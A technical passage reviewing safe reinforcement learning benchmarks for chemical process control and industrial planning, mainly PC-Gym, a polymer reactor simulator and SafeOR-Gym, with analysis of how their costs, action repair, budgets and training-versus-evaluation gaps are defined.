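Pan and colleagues raise the same objection to CMDPs, but whether it holds there depends on the budget. The MPC's plan averages the temperature itself, so cool runs cancel out hot ones. A count of steps above the limit is never negative, so one run cannot cancel out another's violations, and a very small budget does keep violations rare.

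The comparison with MPC favours RL less than it first appears, because the large improvement came from the back-offs, which also work with MPC. Without them, Q-learning broke limits far more often than the MPC on the pigment process and less often in the reactor. Pan and colleagues took both the technique and the pigment process from earlier research that includes a 2020 paper on MPC by Bradford and colleagues. They did not test an MPC with back-offs, which would have been the natural comparison. RL was faster, taking 0.03 seconds per decision against 0.4 for the MPC, but this hardly matters in a reactor that needs a decision every 24 minutes.

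The 1% also depends on the simulator. Pan and colleagues tuned the back-offs on random draws of the uncertain parameters and tested them on further draws from the same distributions. If a real plant varies more than the simulator does, or in ways the simulator leaves out, the same margins will allow more violations.

### Newer benchmarks

Interest in safety limits has grown since PC-Gym appeared. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) stresses the importance of building deterministic or probabilistic safety constraints into RL controllers. Park and colleagues published a review with a set of benchmark problems the same year. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark for industrial planning problems, lists their environments with PC-Gym as ones that model realistic chemical dynamics and disturbances and "enforce operational safety".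 "Enforce" is too strong for PC-Gym, at least, because its simulator can report a violation and continue running.

In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) simulated switching a running reactor from one grade of plastic to another, a situation they found missing from PC-Gym. Their simulator, developed by a team from Imperial College London and Shell, models a tank in which a polymer forms, releasing heat. The policy adjusts the temperature of the cooling jacket and the feed of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction. The three tasks are starting up, changing to a grade that needs a higher temperature (355 kelvin instead of 350), and changing back. Above roughly 365 kelvin, the reaction can run away.

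All training is offline, as Zhang and colleagues had recommended. For each task, Durkin and colleagues recorded 100 runs under simple controllers with randomly chosen tunings, some too conservative to reach the target and others aggressive enough to risk a runaway. They scaled the scores so that the worst recorded run gets 0 and the best gets 100. The recorded runs averaged 44.5 across the three tasks. A policy that imitated them scored 39.5, and implicit Q-learning, which learns to favour the better decisions in the data, scored 92.0.

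Durkin and colleagues then added a correction step that changes each proposed action before it reaches the reactor. A neural network predicts the action's cost, and the correction moves the action in the direction that lowers the prediction. They constrained the network so that the predicted cost has a single minimum and the correction cannot get stuck at a false one. This raised the average prediction error from 0.47 to 2.20 but made the corrections more reliable. The imitating policy's score rose to 71.3. Implicit Q-learning's average score barely changed, at 92.3, but its worst start-up run improved from 72.7 to 81.1.

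Unlike the Industrial Benchmark and SMPL, this simulator defines a cost separately from the reward. The cost measures how far the temperature and polymer concentration are from their targets, rather than counting broken limits. Five degrees too cold therefore adds the same cost as five degrees too hot, although only overheating brings the reactor closer to a runaway. Durkin and colleagues note that an industrial version could add violations of pressure, flow or temperature limits. The reward includes a 1,000-point penalty for a runaway, but according to the formula it applies only when the temperature is more than 50 degrees above the target. With a target of 350 kelvin, the penalty starts above 400 kelvin, about 35 degrees higher than the temperature at which the runaway begins.

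Durkin and colleagues report that the corrected imitating policy kept the reactor within safe bounds in every run of the change back to 350 kelvin, although it overshot more at first. This task requires lowering the temperature, and they say it carries the least danger of a runaway.

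## SafeOR-Gym: how costs are set for scheduling, blending and supply chains

In PC-Gym and similar simulators, an agent controls one process from minute to minute. Planners make higher-level decisions, such as which batches a plant runs this week, how much raw material to order, and when to take a compressor out of service. Operations research is the mathematical study of such decisions. The limits concern tank capacities, delivery times and machines that can do only one job at a time.

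Asha Ramanujam, Can Li and colleagues at Purdue University, with Dimitri Papageorgiou of ExxonMobil, released *SafeOR-Gym* in June 2025. It turns nine planning problems into simulators that return a cost separately from the reward. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published a revised version in 2026.

### Nine planning problems with a separate cost

An older library, *OR-Gym* (Hubbs, Perez and colleagues, 2020), turned classic problems such as packing a knapsack, filling bins and running a supply chain into RL environments. According to its PyPI page, *or-gym*, the library is meant to bring RL to the operations research community. Hubbs and colleagues compared their trained policies with conventional optimisation and rules of thumb. OR-Gym returns only a reward. According to Ramanujam and colleagues, it resets simple violations to the nearest bound and subtracts a penalty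 from the reward for more complicated ones. Lagrangian methods and CPO therefore cannot run on it, just as they cannot run on SMPL.

Ramanujam and colleagues also consider many of OR-Gym's problems too easy, because greedy rules often come close to the optimum without breaking a constraint. They expect simple rules to break constraints in their own environments. That isn't true of all nine, since a basic reordering rule comes within 3% of the optimum in their supply-chain problem. The problems in the two libraries are similar in size, averaging 32 actions per step in SafeOR-Gym and 57 in OR-Gym. SafeOR-Gym's added difficulty comes from interacting constraints and from mixing on-off decisions with continuous ones.

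Under SafeOR-Gym's rule, failures that aren't critical to safety, such as late deliveries, lower the reward, while breaches of safety-critical or physical limits, such as negative stock, add to the cost. All nine environments work with the CMDP algorithms in OmniSafe.

| Environment | Decisions | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTNEnv (batch plant) | Batch size for each task | Sales, minus utilities, raw materials and unmet demand | Stock outside its limits, missing equipment, repaired actions |
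| STNEnv (batch plant) | Batch size for each task on each machine | As in RTNEnv | As in RTNEnv |
| UCEnv (power generators) | Which generators run, and their output | Minus fuel, start-ups, shutdowns, unmet demand and missing reserves | Switching too soon, changing output too fast, overloading lines |
| GTEPEnv (grid expansion) | Generators to build, power sent between regions | Minus construction | Too many generators in a region, unmet demand |
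| BlendingEnv | Purchases, flows between tanks, sales | Sales, minus purchases and pumping | Stock outside its limits, filling and emptying a blender at once, products outside specification |
| InvMgmtEnv (supply chain) | Order on each route | Sales, minus purchases, production, storage and unmet demand | Orders, stocks, sales or backlog outside their limits |
| GridStorageEnv (grid with batteries) | Generator output, battery use, deliberate power cuts, voltage angles | Minus fuel, emergency generation and power cuts | Actions or states outside their limits, power that doesn't balance |
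| SchedMaintEnv (compressors) | Output, maintenance, outside purchases | Minus electricity and outside purchases | Maintenance too early, too late or interrupted; changing output during maintenance; missed demand |
| ASUEnv (air separation) | Hourly production | Minus production expenses | Stock outside its limits, missed demand |

### One step in the batch plant

RTNEnv is the clearest example of how such a cost arises. It models scheduling as a resource task network, in which tasks turn raw materials into intermediates and then products. Each task occupies one or more machines while it runs. The policy's inputs are the current stocks, the deliveries due from unfinished tasks and the demand for the rest of the episode. In the published experiments, the plant has three tasks, three machines and two products, and an episode lasts 30 periods.

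For each task, the policy outputs a number $a$ between −1 and 1. The simulator converts it into a requested batch size,

$$q=\frac{a+1}{2}\,(V^{\max}-V^{\min})+V^{\min},$$

where $V^{\min}$ and $V^{\max}$ are the smallest and largest batches the task allows. With bounds of 10 and 50 tonnes, an output of 0.5 requests $0.75\times 40+10=40$ tonnes.

Next comes action repair, which SafeOR-Gym calls sanitization. For each ingredient $r$, the simulator works out the largest batch that the stock $X_r$ can supply without falling below its minimum:

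$$b_r=\frac{\max(0,\;X_r-X_r^{\min})}{|\nu_r|}.$$

Here $\nu_r$ is the amount of the ingredient used per tonne of batch. Suppose the plant holds 65 tonnes of an ingredient, must keep 5, and uses 2 for every tonne it makes. Then $b_r=(65-5)/2=30$. The ingredient with the smallest $b_r$ sets the limit, so if the others allow more, the simulator reduces the request from 40 to a final batch $\tilde q$ of 30. If the stock allowed only 9 tonnes, less than the minimum batch of 10, the simulator would cancel the batch. It also cancels a batch when a machine the task needs is busy.

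The simulator then removes the ingredients, which leaves 5 tonnes in this example. It holds the output in a queue until the processing time is over. Deliveries from earlier batches arrive in the same step. Finally, the simulator clips every stock to its permitted range. If a tank with a capacity of 100 tonnes holds 90 and receives 30, the simulator sets the new stock to 100 and discards the other 20 tonnes.

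The cost for the step has four terms:

$$C=C^{\text{low}}+C^{\text{high}}+C^{\text{equip}}+\lambda\,C^{\text{repair}}.$$

The first two terms count stocks outside their limits. The indicator $\mathbb{I}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise:

$$C^{\text{low}}=\sum_{r\,\in\,\text{intermediates, products}}\mathbb{I}[X_r<X_r^{\min}],\qquad C^{\text{high}}=\sum_{r}\mathbb{I}[X_r>X_r^{\max}].$$

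Raw materials do not appear in $C^{\text{low}}$, because the designers treat a shortfall there as an order from a supplier and subtract its price from the reward. The equipment term counts tasks $i$ that start without a machine $e$ they need, and the repair term adds up the changes to the requested batches:

$$C^{\text{equip}}=\sum_i\sum_{e\,\in\,K_i}\mathbb{I}[\tilde q_i>0]\;\mathbb{I}[X_e<1],\qquad C^{\text{repair}}=\sum_i|\tilde q_i-q_i|.$$

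$K_i$ is the set of machines that task $i$ uses, and $X_e$ is 1 when machine $e$ is free. The coefficient $\lambda$ is a fixed setting of the environment, unrelated to the weight in a Lagrangian method. In the example, the repair changes 40 to 30 and adds $10\lambda$ to the cost. If the overflowing tank belongs to the same plant, the overflow adds 1.

By these formulas, the repair removes some of the violations that the other terms are meant to count.

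| Term | Can it be above zero after repair? |
|---|---|
| Stock too low | Only if several tasks draw on the same intermediate. Each check sees the whole stock, so two tasks can each pass and together take too much. |
| Stock too high | Yes. The repair checks the ingredients of a batch but not whether its output will fit in the tank. |
| Missing equipment | No. A batch whose machine is busy has already become zero. |
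| Repair | Yes, whenever the simulator changes a request. |

This reading depends on the simulator counting stock violations before it clips the stocks, because clipping removes them. The equipment term is less certain because the paper's training plots show a few equipment violations. The software may therefore count requests for a busy machine instead of batches that start.

Under the scaling formula, the policy's lowest possible output, −1, maps to the minimum batch of 10 tonnes, so the policy cannot request zero. While a machine is busy, the simulator cancels every request for it, and each cancellation adds at least $10\lambda$ to the cost. A machine that stays busy for two further steps therefore adds at least $20\lambda$, even if the policy makes no mistakes. This alone would make a low enough budget impossible to meet. The problem would not arise if the minimum batch were zero.

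Unlike in SMPL, a broken limit does not end the episode, which always continues to the last period.

### Blending, inventory and maintenance

The difficulty in BlendingEnv is meeting product quality limits. In the experiments, the plant buys two raw streams, mixes them in four blenders and sells two products over six periods. Each product has two properties that must stay within upper and lower limits. A blender's output depends on everything that went into it earlier, which makes the set of acceptable plans nonconvex, meaning that the average of two acceptable plans can be unacceptable.

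Suppose stream A contains 1% sulphur and stream B contains 3%. A low-sulphur product may contain at most 1.5%, and a high-sulphur product must contain between 2.5% and 3.5%. A planner could fill a blender with ten tonnes of A and sell it as the low-sulphur product, or with ten tonnes of B and sell it as the high-sulphur product. Halfway between these plans, the blender holds five tonnes of each stream at 2% sulphur, which is outside both products' limits. An algorithm that changes its policy in small steps may have to pass through such plans to get from one good plan to a better one.

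The simulator adds a fixed cost for each property of a blend that is outside its specification, no matter how far outside. It still delivers the blend and counts the full price as revenue. Filling and emptying a blender in the same period is also forbidden, and if a policy tries to do both, the simulator cancels the outflow and adds a fixed cost.

The main difficulty in InvMgmtEnv is delay. Two suppliers serve three producers, who ship through two distributors to one retailer. Every route takes one day, so raw material ordered today takes at least three days to reach the retailer as a finished product. The policy has to order ahead of demand without filling the warehouses.

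In practice, however, the algorithms mainly had to learn to avoid placing orders below zero or above a route's capacity. According to the training plots, they all ended up with almost no violations of the limits on stock, sales and backlog. The scaling formula maps outputs between −1 and 1 onto orders between zero and full capacity, so an order is out of range only when the policy's output is. With a capacity of 100 units, an output of 1.2 becomes an order for 110. The simulator cuts it to 100 and adds a cost proportional to the excess of 10. When the cost falls in this environment, it is therefore mainly because the policy has learned to keep its outputs in range.

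SchedMaintEnv is hard because maintenance decisions affect production many days later. Three compressors in an air separation unit, which splits air into gases such as oxygen and nitrogen, have to meet demand for 31 days. The plant cannot store gas, so production plus outside purchases must match demand every day. Each compressor needs maintenance before it reaches its mean time to failure, but not too soon after its previous maintenance, and it produces nothing until the work is finished. If two compressors come due in the same week, the policy has to service one early, preferably while demand is low. A policy that delays maintenance because electricity is cheap today can make a shortage unavoidable ten days later.

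### Whether a shortage is unsafe or only expensive

Every environment except BlendingEnv accounts for unmet demand in the reward, the cost or both. RTNEnv, STNEnv, UCEnv and GridStorageEnv subtract it from the reward, while GTEPEnv, SchedMaintEnv and ASUEnv add it to the cost. InvMgmtEnv lowers the reward whenever there is a backlog and adds a cost only when the backlog exceeds a limit.

With these two treatments, a researcher who looks only at cost can judge the same failure safe in one environment and very unsafe in another. In UCEnv, a policy that keeps every generator off leaves all customers without power, but its cost is zero once the generators have shut down, because the cost covers only switching times, changes in output and line loads. In GTEPEnv, a policy that never builds a generator also leaves customers without power. It earns the highest possible reward, zero, because it spends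 nothing, but its cost grows with the square of the shortage.

It is reasonable to put a price on many shortages. A chemical company that ships late loses a sale and perhaps pays a refund, and a planner can weigh that loss against the expense of spare capacity. RTNEnv prices shortages this way. If a product sells for 10, each missing unit loses the 10 in revenue and incurs a further penalty of 15, so delivering an extra unit increases the reward whenever it costs less than 25 to make. Grid planners often price unserved power similarly.

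The objection to pricing shortages is that a policy can allow any amount of shortage as long as avoiding it would cost more than the penalty. The factor of 1.5 in RTNEnv is a fixed penalty weight of the kind Ray and colleagues criticised. A cost with a budget limits the average shortage, regardless of how much a larger shortage would save.

The designers' rule doesn't settle whether a violation should add to the cost or only lower the reward. A blackout seems at least as critical to safety as delivering too much nitrogen, yet in UCEnv a blackout lowers only the reward, while in SchedMaintEnv surplus nitrogen adds to the cost. Anyone comparing algorithms across the suite needs to read each environment's reward and cost formulas before calling a low-cost policy safe.

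### What a budget of 25 means in mixed units

In Safety Gym's robot tasks, a budget of 25 allows 25 unsafe steps. RTNEnv's cost instead adds the number of violations to the number of tonnes by which repairs change batches. With $\lambda=1$, a budget of 25 allows 25 overflows of any size, or two repairs that each cut a batch from 40 to 30 tonnes and add 10 to the cost.

If someone enters the same plant in kilograms, the repair from 40,000 to 30,000 adds 10,000 to the cost, which is 400 times the budget, while an overflow still adds 1. An algorithm trained to lower the cost would then accept thousands of overflows to avoid one repair. Whoever changes the units would have to divide $\lambda$ by 1,000 to restore the old balance.

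In UCEnv and GTEPEnv, the relative weight of different parts of the cost depends on the units used. UCEnv applies the same penalty factor to the number of generators switched on or off too soon and to the number of megawatts by which a generator exceeds its permitted change in output, so switching off one generator too early counts as much as one megawatt of excess. The cost in GTEPEnv includes a fixed charge for any shortage and the square of the unmet demand. Changing the unit from megawatts to gigawatts divides the unmet demand by a thousand and its square by a million, but leaves the fixed charge unchanged.

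To pick the best algorithm in each environment, the 2025 version of the SafeOR-Gym paper first removed those with high costs. Where the lowest cost was zero, it kept every algorithm with a cost below 25, whether costs were measured in events, tonnes or squared megawatts.

A benchmark can fix this in two simple ways. It can divide each violation by its own limit, which removes the units, so a tank 10% over capacity adds 0.1 whether its contents are measured in tonnes or kilograms. Or it can keep the costs separate and give each its own budget. SafeOR-Gym adds all the costs into one number for training, but Ramanujam and colleagues plot each type of violation separately. Those plots are easier to interpret than the total because a reader can tell an overflowing tank from a corrected request.

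### The case for repairing actions, and the case against

BlendingEnv lets the user choose among three ways to handle an impossible action. Suppose a policy's action would send 15 tonnes to one blender and 25 to another from a tank that can supply only 20. The "prop" setting halves both flows, to 7.5 and 12.5. The "disable" setting cancels both. The "none" setting lets both go ahead, and the simulator then clips the tank's stock to its minimum.

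Under the "none" setting, 40 tonnes arrive in the blenders although only 20 left the tank. A policy can also sell product it doesn't have, and the reward includes the revenue. In the 2025 experiments, one algorithm earned 1,800 under this setting, which equals the best possible legitimate profit, but it incurred a cost of 67,750. Because policies can earn this reward by creating material out of nothing, it is a poor measure of how well they would run a plant.

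The main reason for repair is to keep the simulation physically possible. Repair also lets the episode continue, and the size of the correction gives the training algorithm more information than counting each violation as 1 would. For example, a request for 32 tonnes when 30 are available adds $2\lambda$ to the cost, while a request for 50 adds $20\lambda$. Real plants have something similar, since a pump cannot deliver liquid that isn't there, and an interlock, which automatically blocks unsafe commands, can block a start command to a machine that is already running.

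But repair changes what the cost measures. In UCEnv, all three cost terms record attempts that the simulator corrected. The simulator keeps a generator running when the policy tries to switch it off too soon, and it limits the flow on a line before calculating how much power arrives, so a cost of 50 does not mean that any generator wore out or any line overheated. RTNEnv's total combines requests that the simulator corrected before they caused a problem with tank overflows that did occur. BlendingEnv's cost for a product outside specification records something that happened in the simulation.

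Repair can also let a policy succeed without learning how much to request. With 30 tonnes available, requests for 35, 40 and 50 tonnes all produce the same batch and reward. Only the cost differs, and a policy that is under budget has no incentive to reduce it. It can keep requesting too much and rely on the simulator to calculate the right amount from the exact stock levels. If the software in a real plant rejected the whole batch when a request was excessive, the same policy would produce nothing.

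Clipping stocks also hides the consequences of a violation. If a tank is overfilled by 20 tonnes, the simulator removes the excess product, the policy receives a cost of 1, and the next step starts with a full, working tank. A real overflow could cause a spill or block a reactor, affecting every later batch.

If operators install the repair step along with the policy, the repaired actions are what matter for safety, and a high repair cost is mostly a sign of inefficiency. Durkin and colleagues treated their correction step as part of the controller, so they tested the combination that would run the reactor. If the repair exists only in the simulator, the policy's raw requests matter, and a researcher should also test the policy under a different repair rule to see how much it relies on the original one. Either way, a published result is more useful if it states the repair cost separately.

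Ramanujam and colleagues themselves say that penalties and after-the-fact corrections cannot guarantee feasibility. They would like to see algorithms that choose only among permitted actions, or neural networks with a final layer that prevents infeasible outputs. Such a policy would not need the repair step, and its cost would consist of the remaining violations.

### Small problems with known answers

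The problems in the experiments are small by industrial standards. UCEnv has five generators and 24 hourly steps, the battery grid has three nodes, and the batch plant has three tasks. Most of the problems are deterministic, so demand, prices and equipment behavior are the same in every episode. InvMgmtEnv's description includes random demand, but the original experiments kept demand fixed. The revised version adds a random variant of the maintenance problem.

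Ramanujam and colleagues explain that, for a deterministic problem, an optimisation solver such as Gurobi can find the best plan for the whole episode that respects every constraint, even when the problem is nonconvex. Keeping the problems small makes this practical. The plan is a stricter oracle than PC-Gym's because it covers the whole episode. A policy can beat it only by breaking the limits, as the one that built no generators did, so the comparison is meaningful only when the constraint-violation cost is low.

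Knowing the optimum makes it possible to tell a hard problem from a weak algorithm, but a deterministic test leaves out much of the reason for using RL. When every episode is identical, a fixed list of actions can score as well as a policy that responds to observations, and the solver has already produced such a list. A plant needs a controller mainly when events depart from the plan, such as when a delivery is late or a compressor fails earlier than expected. Ramanujam and colleagues name uncertainty as one of the first things to add to the suite.

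## SafeOR-Gym's results: why costs in training and evaluation differ

Ramanujam and colleagues trained eight constrained algorithms from OmniSafe on SafeOR-Gym's problems, all with a cost budget of 25. The 2025 version of the paper covered CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian, CRPO, P3O and DDPG-Lagrangian. The 2026 version added SAC-Lagrangian, SAC-PID (which sets the weight on cost with a PID rule) and FOCOPS, a trust-region method that replaces CPO's optimisation step with a closed formula. DDPG-Lagrangian and the two SAC methods reuse stored experience from earlier episodes, while the other five learn only from fresh episodes.

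In each training epoch, the policy runs a batch of episodes, from 10 in the supply-chain problem to 128 in the batch plants, and the algorithm uses the results to improve the policy. After training, Ramanujam and colleagues ran each policy for ten evaluation episodes and compared its average reward with the optimum from the Gurobi solver. For several policies, the cost in evaluation was very different from the cost at the end of training, although both came from the same simulator. This gap is separate from the simulation-to-reality gap, which appears only when a policy controls physical equipment.

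### Solved and unsolved problems

Ramanujam and colleagues say that an algorithm reaches "reasonable optimality" on a problem if its reward is within 35% of the optimum and its cost is below 25. The table shows the highest reward that any algorithm achieved within the budget.

| Problem | Optimal reward | Highest reward within budget | Shortfall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain (InvMgmtEnv) | 11,266 | 7,599 (CRPO) | 33% | 0 |
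| Compressor maintenance (SchedMaintEnv) | −1,222 | −1,273 (TRPO-Lagrangian) | 4% | 19.9 |
| Power generators (UCEnv) | −197,258 | −218,334 (TRPO-Lagrangian) | 11% | 9.2 |
| Grid with batteries (GridStorageEnv) | −54,173 | −68,691 (SAC-Lagrangian) | 27% | 0.03 |
| Grid expansion (GTEPEnv) | −267.7 | −298 (CRPO) | 11% | 0 |
| Blending (BlendingEnv) | 1,800 | none | – | 180 or more |
| Batch plant (RTNEnv) | 363.8 | none | – | 71 or more |
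| Batch plant (STNEnv) | 363.8 | none | – | 71 or more |

Some algorithms also solved the random variant of the maintenance problem and a version of the generator problem with a transmission network. Every algorithm had a cost above 11,000 on the air separation problem, ASUEnv.

A 35% margin is generous. In the supply chain problem, CRPO passes although its reward is a third below the optimum. The basic reordering rule, which orders a fixed quantity whenever stock falls to a set level, earned 44% more than CRPO. In the generator problem, total charges of 266,000 would pass, although 197,000 is enough.

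A policy can also meet the cost limit while violating constraints. On the maintenance problem, TRPO-Lagrangian passes with a cost of 19.9, while CRPO fails with 25.6. This cost combines maintenance errors with surplus gas, so a difference of less than six units is weak evidence of which policy is safer.

On the blending problem, the five algorithms without replay earned almost nothing, about what a plant would earn if it neither bought nor sold, but still had costs between 180 and 270. During training, CPO, CRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian learned to keep stocks within their limits but increasingly broke the rule against filling and emptying a blender at once. The two SAC methods earned 225 and 524, with costs above 33,000. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that the nonconvex constraints make steady improvement difficult on this problem, which fits the earlier example of two acceptable blends with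 an unacceptable one between them.

SafeOR-Gym attributes the batch plants' results to the combination of on-off decisions and delayed effects, but part of the cost may also have been unavoidable. For example, RTNEnv's scaling formula can force repairs while a machine is busy. CPO, CRPO, P3O and TRPO-Lagrangian all finished RTNEnv with a cost of exactly 71, although their rewards ranged from −33 to −12. Four policies that made different mistakes would be unlikely to reach the same total. If the unavoidable part was above 25, no algorithm could have met the budget.

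Training on RTNEnv was also short, at 7 to 21 minutes per algorithm, compared with roughly 4 to 9 hours on UCEnv. These times depend on simulator speed as well as the number of episodes, but Ramanujam and colleagues describe learning on both batch plants as slow, so longer runs might have helped.

### TRPO-Lagrangian's lead

The 2026 version uses Pareto efficiency to compare algorithms without deciding how much reward a unit of cost is worth. An algorithm is Pareto-efficient on a problem if no other algorithm does at least as well on both reward and cost and better on at least one. Ramanujam and colleagues then pick the best Pareto-efficient algorithm using a score that combines reward and cost. The counts below cover eight problems, including both variants of the maintenance problem. The fifth column is calculated from the rewards and costs in the paper's appendix.

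| Algorithm | Cost within 25 | Reasonable optimality | Pareto-efficient | Pareto-efficient and cost within 25 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| CPO | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CRPO | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| P3O | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| SAC-PID | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| DDPG-Lagrangian | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

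TRPO-Lagrangian leads in every column, but the order of the other algorithms depends on the measure. SAC-Lagrangian ranks second in Pareto efficiency but met the budget on only two problems, and on one of those, the supply chain, it had the lowest reward of any algorithm.

Pareto efficiency is weak evidence that a policy is safe, because the policy with the highest reward is always Pareto efficient, however many limits it breaks. On the original maintenance problem, SAC-Lagrangian and SAC-PID tie for best with a cost of 11,461. They spend less than a quarter as much as the cheapest legitimate plan, largely because they leave demand unmet. TRPO-Lagrangian would have won under the 2025 version's rule, which first excluded algorithms with high costs.

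Ramanujam and colleagues conclude that trust-region methods are more stable than methods with replay. The table supports this, but the experiment can't show that replay is the reason. The algorithms with replay also differ from the others in how they explore and how they update the policy, and no algorithm was run both with and without replay.

### How large the gaps are

Let $C_{\text{train}}$ be a policy's average cost per episode in the final training epoch and $C_{\text{eval}}$ its average cost in evaluation. Ramanujam and colleagues call the gap significant if

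$$|C_{\text{eval}}-C_{\text{train}}|>100\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{|C_{\text{eval}}-C_{\text{train}}|}{|C_{\text{train}}|}>0.3.$$

They apply the same test to rewards. If the training figure is smaller than 0.1, only the absolute difference counts.

The table lists significant gaps among the five original algorithms on the first three problems and among all eight on the last three.

| Problem | Gap in reward | Gap in cost | Cost in evaluation |
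|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | – | P3O | 0 |
| Compressor maintenance | – | P3O | 752 |
| Blending | P3O, DDPG-Lagrangian | P3O | 270 |
| Grid expansion | P3O, FOCOPS, SAC-PID, SAC-Lagrangian | P3O | 79 |
| Generators with a network | – | SAC-PID, SAC-Lagrangian | 153, 196 |
| Air separation | – | CPO, CRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian, DDPG-Lagrangian | 13,130 to 25,563 |

The algorithms added in 2026 also show differences between training and evaluation on the other problems, including a difference in cost for SAC-Lagrangian on the battery grid. For FOCOPS, training and evaluation costs differ in three environments.

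A gap between training and evaluation costs can mean that a policy became safer in evaluation. P3O's evaluation cost in the supply chain was zero, so its training cost must have been above 100 for the difference to count as a gap. By the same reasoning, P3O's training cost on grid expansion must have been above 179, and SAC-Lagrangian's on the battery grid above 100. All three policies broke fewer limits in evaluation than in training, or broke them by less.

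The test can also miss gaps that matter. Its absolute threshold is four times the budget, so a policy whose cost rose from 20 in training to 115 in evaluation would not be counted as having a significant gap, even though it met the budget in training and exceeded it more than fourfold in evaluation. A test based on the budget, such as whether a policy complied in training but not in evaluation, would catch this case.

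### Three explanations without a test

Ramanujam and colleagues offer a different explanation for each type of algorithm. For methods with replay, they point to outdated cost estimates. P3O may adjust its penalty too slowly, especially where a small policy change crosses a limit. FOCOPS and CPO make cautious updates, so their gaps should mainly reflect slow progress on reward rather than constraint violations.

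SafeOR-Gym reports no experiments that isolate any of these mechanisms, and two of its results fit the last explanation poorly. First, FOCOPS has significant cost gaps in three environments. Second, CPO had about nine violations of the storage limits towards the end of training on the air separation problem, among the fewest of any algorithm, but its cost in evaluation was 25,563, the second highest.

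A poor cost estimate or a slow penalty can explain why a policy misses its budget, but neither is enough to explain why the two costs differ. OmniSafe records the training cost by adding up the costs of episodes that the policy has run, just as an evaluator does. If the same policy acted in the same way and under the same conditions in training and evaluation, the averages would differ only by chance. A systematic gap therefore requires a difference in how the policy acts, which version of it acts, or the conditions in which it acts.

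A simple experiment would separate the first two of these. After training, a researcher would freeze the policy and run it twice, once with the random noise that it uses in training and once without. Writing $C_{\text{noisy}}$ and $C_{\text{quiet}}$ for the two costs, the gap for an evaluation without noise splits into two parts:

$$C_{\text{quiet}}-C_{\text{train}}=(C_{\text{quiet}}-C_{\text{noisy}})+(C_{\text{noisy}}-C_{\text{train}}).$$

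The difference in cost between runs with and without noise is the effect of the noise. The rest of the gap between training and evaluation costs comes mostly from changes in the policy during training. The extra runs take very little time compared with training.

### Random actions in training, average actions in evaluation

Most of these policies output the mean and spread of a bell curve and draw the action from that curve at random, which lets the algorithm discover better actions. During evaluation, a researcher can keep drawing actions at random or always use the mean.

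Suppose a pump's limit is 50 litres per minute, and a policy sets its flow with a mean of 48 and a standard deviation of 2. In training, the sampled action exceeds the limit in about 16% of steps. With a cost of 1 per violation, the total over 1,000 steps is about 159. In evaluation with the mean action, the pump always runs at 48 and the cost is zero.

The noise also affects what the policy learns. To meet a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps, a Lagrangian method has to lower the mean to about 46.1 litres, where only 2.5% of random actions exceed the limit. In evaluation, the policy then stays almost four litres below a limit that it could have approached safely, so it earns less reward than the equipment allows. The training cost also overstates the danger.

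The opposite happens when the unsafe actions lie between two safe ranges. Suppose a compressor vibrates dangerously between 40% and 60% of full speed but runs well on either side. A policy with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points picks a speed in the dangerous band 38% of the time during training. If evaluation uses the mean action, the compressor always runs in that band. If both sides are equally good, training gives no clear signal about which way to move the mean. In the online discussion *Mean or Mode of Action Distribution when Evaluating Policy Gradient Agents*, Luca Anzalone (2023) gives a similar example: a vehicle can take a good path on the left or the right, but the average of the two steering commands sends it down a poor path in the middle.

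In SafeOR-Gym's maintenance problem, rounding could make costs differ between training and evaluation. For each compressor, the policy outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the simulator rounds it to decide whether to start maintenance. If the mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.1, a random draw in training rounds up to 1 on 31% of days, so the compressor has an 84% chance of getting maintenance within five days. In evaluation with the mean action, 0.45 always rounds down to 0, so the policy never requests maintenance. The simulator eventually forces it and adds a cost for the delay.

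The best policy for a constrained problem can be random. Suppose a planner chooses between a risky plan with a reward of 10 and a cost of 50, and a safe plan with a reward of 4 and a cost of 0. With a budget of 25, the best policy picks each plan half the time, for an average reward of 7 and an average cost of 25. If an evaluator always takes the more likely plan, a tiny change in the probabilities can switch the cost between 0 and 50. *Deploying a learned policy under "explore=False / True"*, a thread on the forum of the Ray software project, quotes a related warning from RLlib, another RL library, that turning off exploration in evaluation means the evaluator will not use the optimal policy if that policy is random.

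In software libraries, default settings that are easy to overlook determine whether a policy takes its mean action or a randomly drawn one. By default, the popular RL library Stable-Baselines3 evaluates a policy using its mean action over ten episodes (*Evaluation Helper*). OmniSafe's action function draws actions at random unless the caller requests the mean.

SafeOR-Gym's results suggest that its evaluation used each policy's mean action. Four policies have a cost of exactly 71 on RTNEnv, which is hard to explain otherwise because random batch sizes would normally make their average costs differ at least slightly. SAC-Lagrangian and SAC-PID also match to two decimal places in both reward and cost on the original maintenance problem, though this could also happen if both policies always push their outputs to the same extremes.

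Most of the problems are deterministic. If the evaluation did use the policy's mean action, the ten episodes on each of these problems were identical and gave no more information than one.

### A policy that changes while its cost is averaged

According to OmniSafe's *Base On-policy Algorithms*, in each epoch of an algorithm without replay, the policy runs its episodes, the algorithm updates the policy, and the software then records the results. The final training cost therefore comes from episodes run before the last update, whereas an evaluation of the finished policy measures its cost after that update.

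One update usually changes little, but the direction of the change can be predictable. For example, if CRPO's last epoch has a cost of 24, the final update optimizes only the return, and the evaluated policy's cost may well exceed 25.

OmniSafe's logging code can also average the training cost over a window of recent values, which may span more than one epoch. With 10 episodes per epoch and a window of 100 episodes, the recorded cost would mix ten versions of the policy. Suppose their costs fell steadily from 200 to 20, and the last update brought the cost to 0. The recorded training cost would be 110 and the evaluation cost 0. This gap would be significant by SafeOR-Gym's test, even though the policy was only improving. P3O's gap in the supply chain could have arisen this way, since its evaluation cost was zero and each epoch had only 10 episodes.

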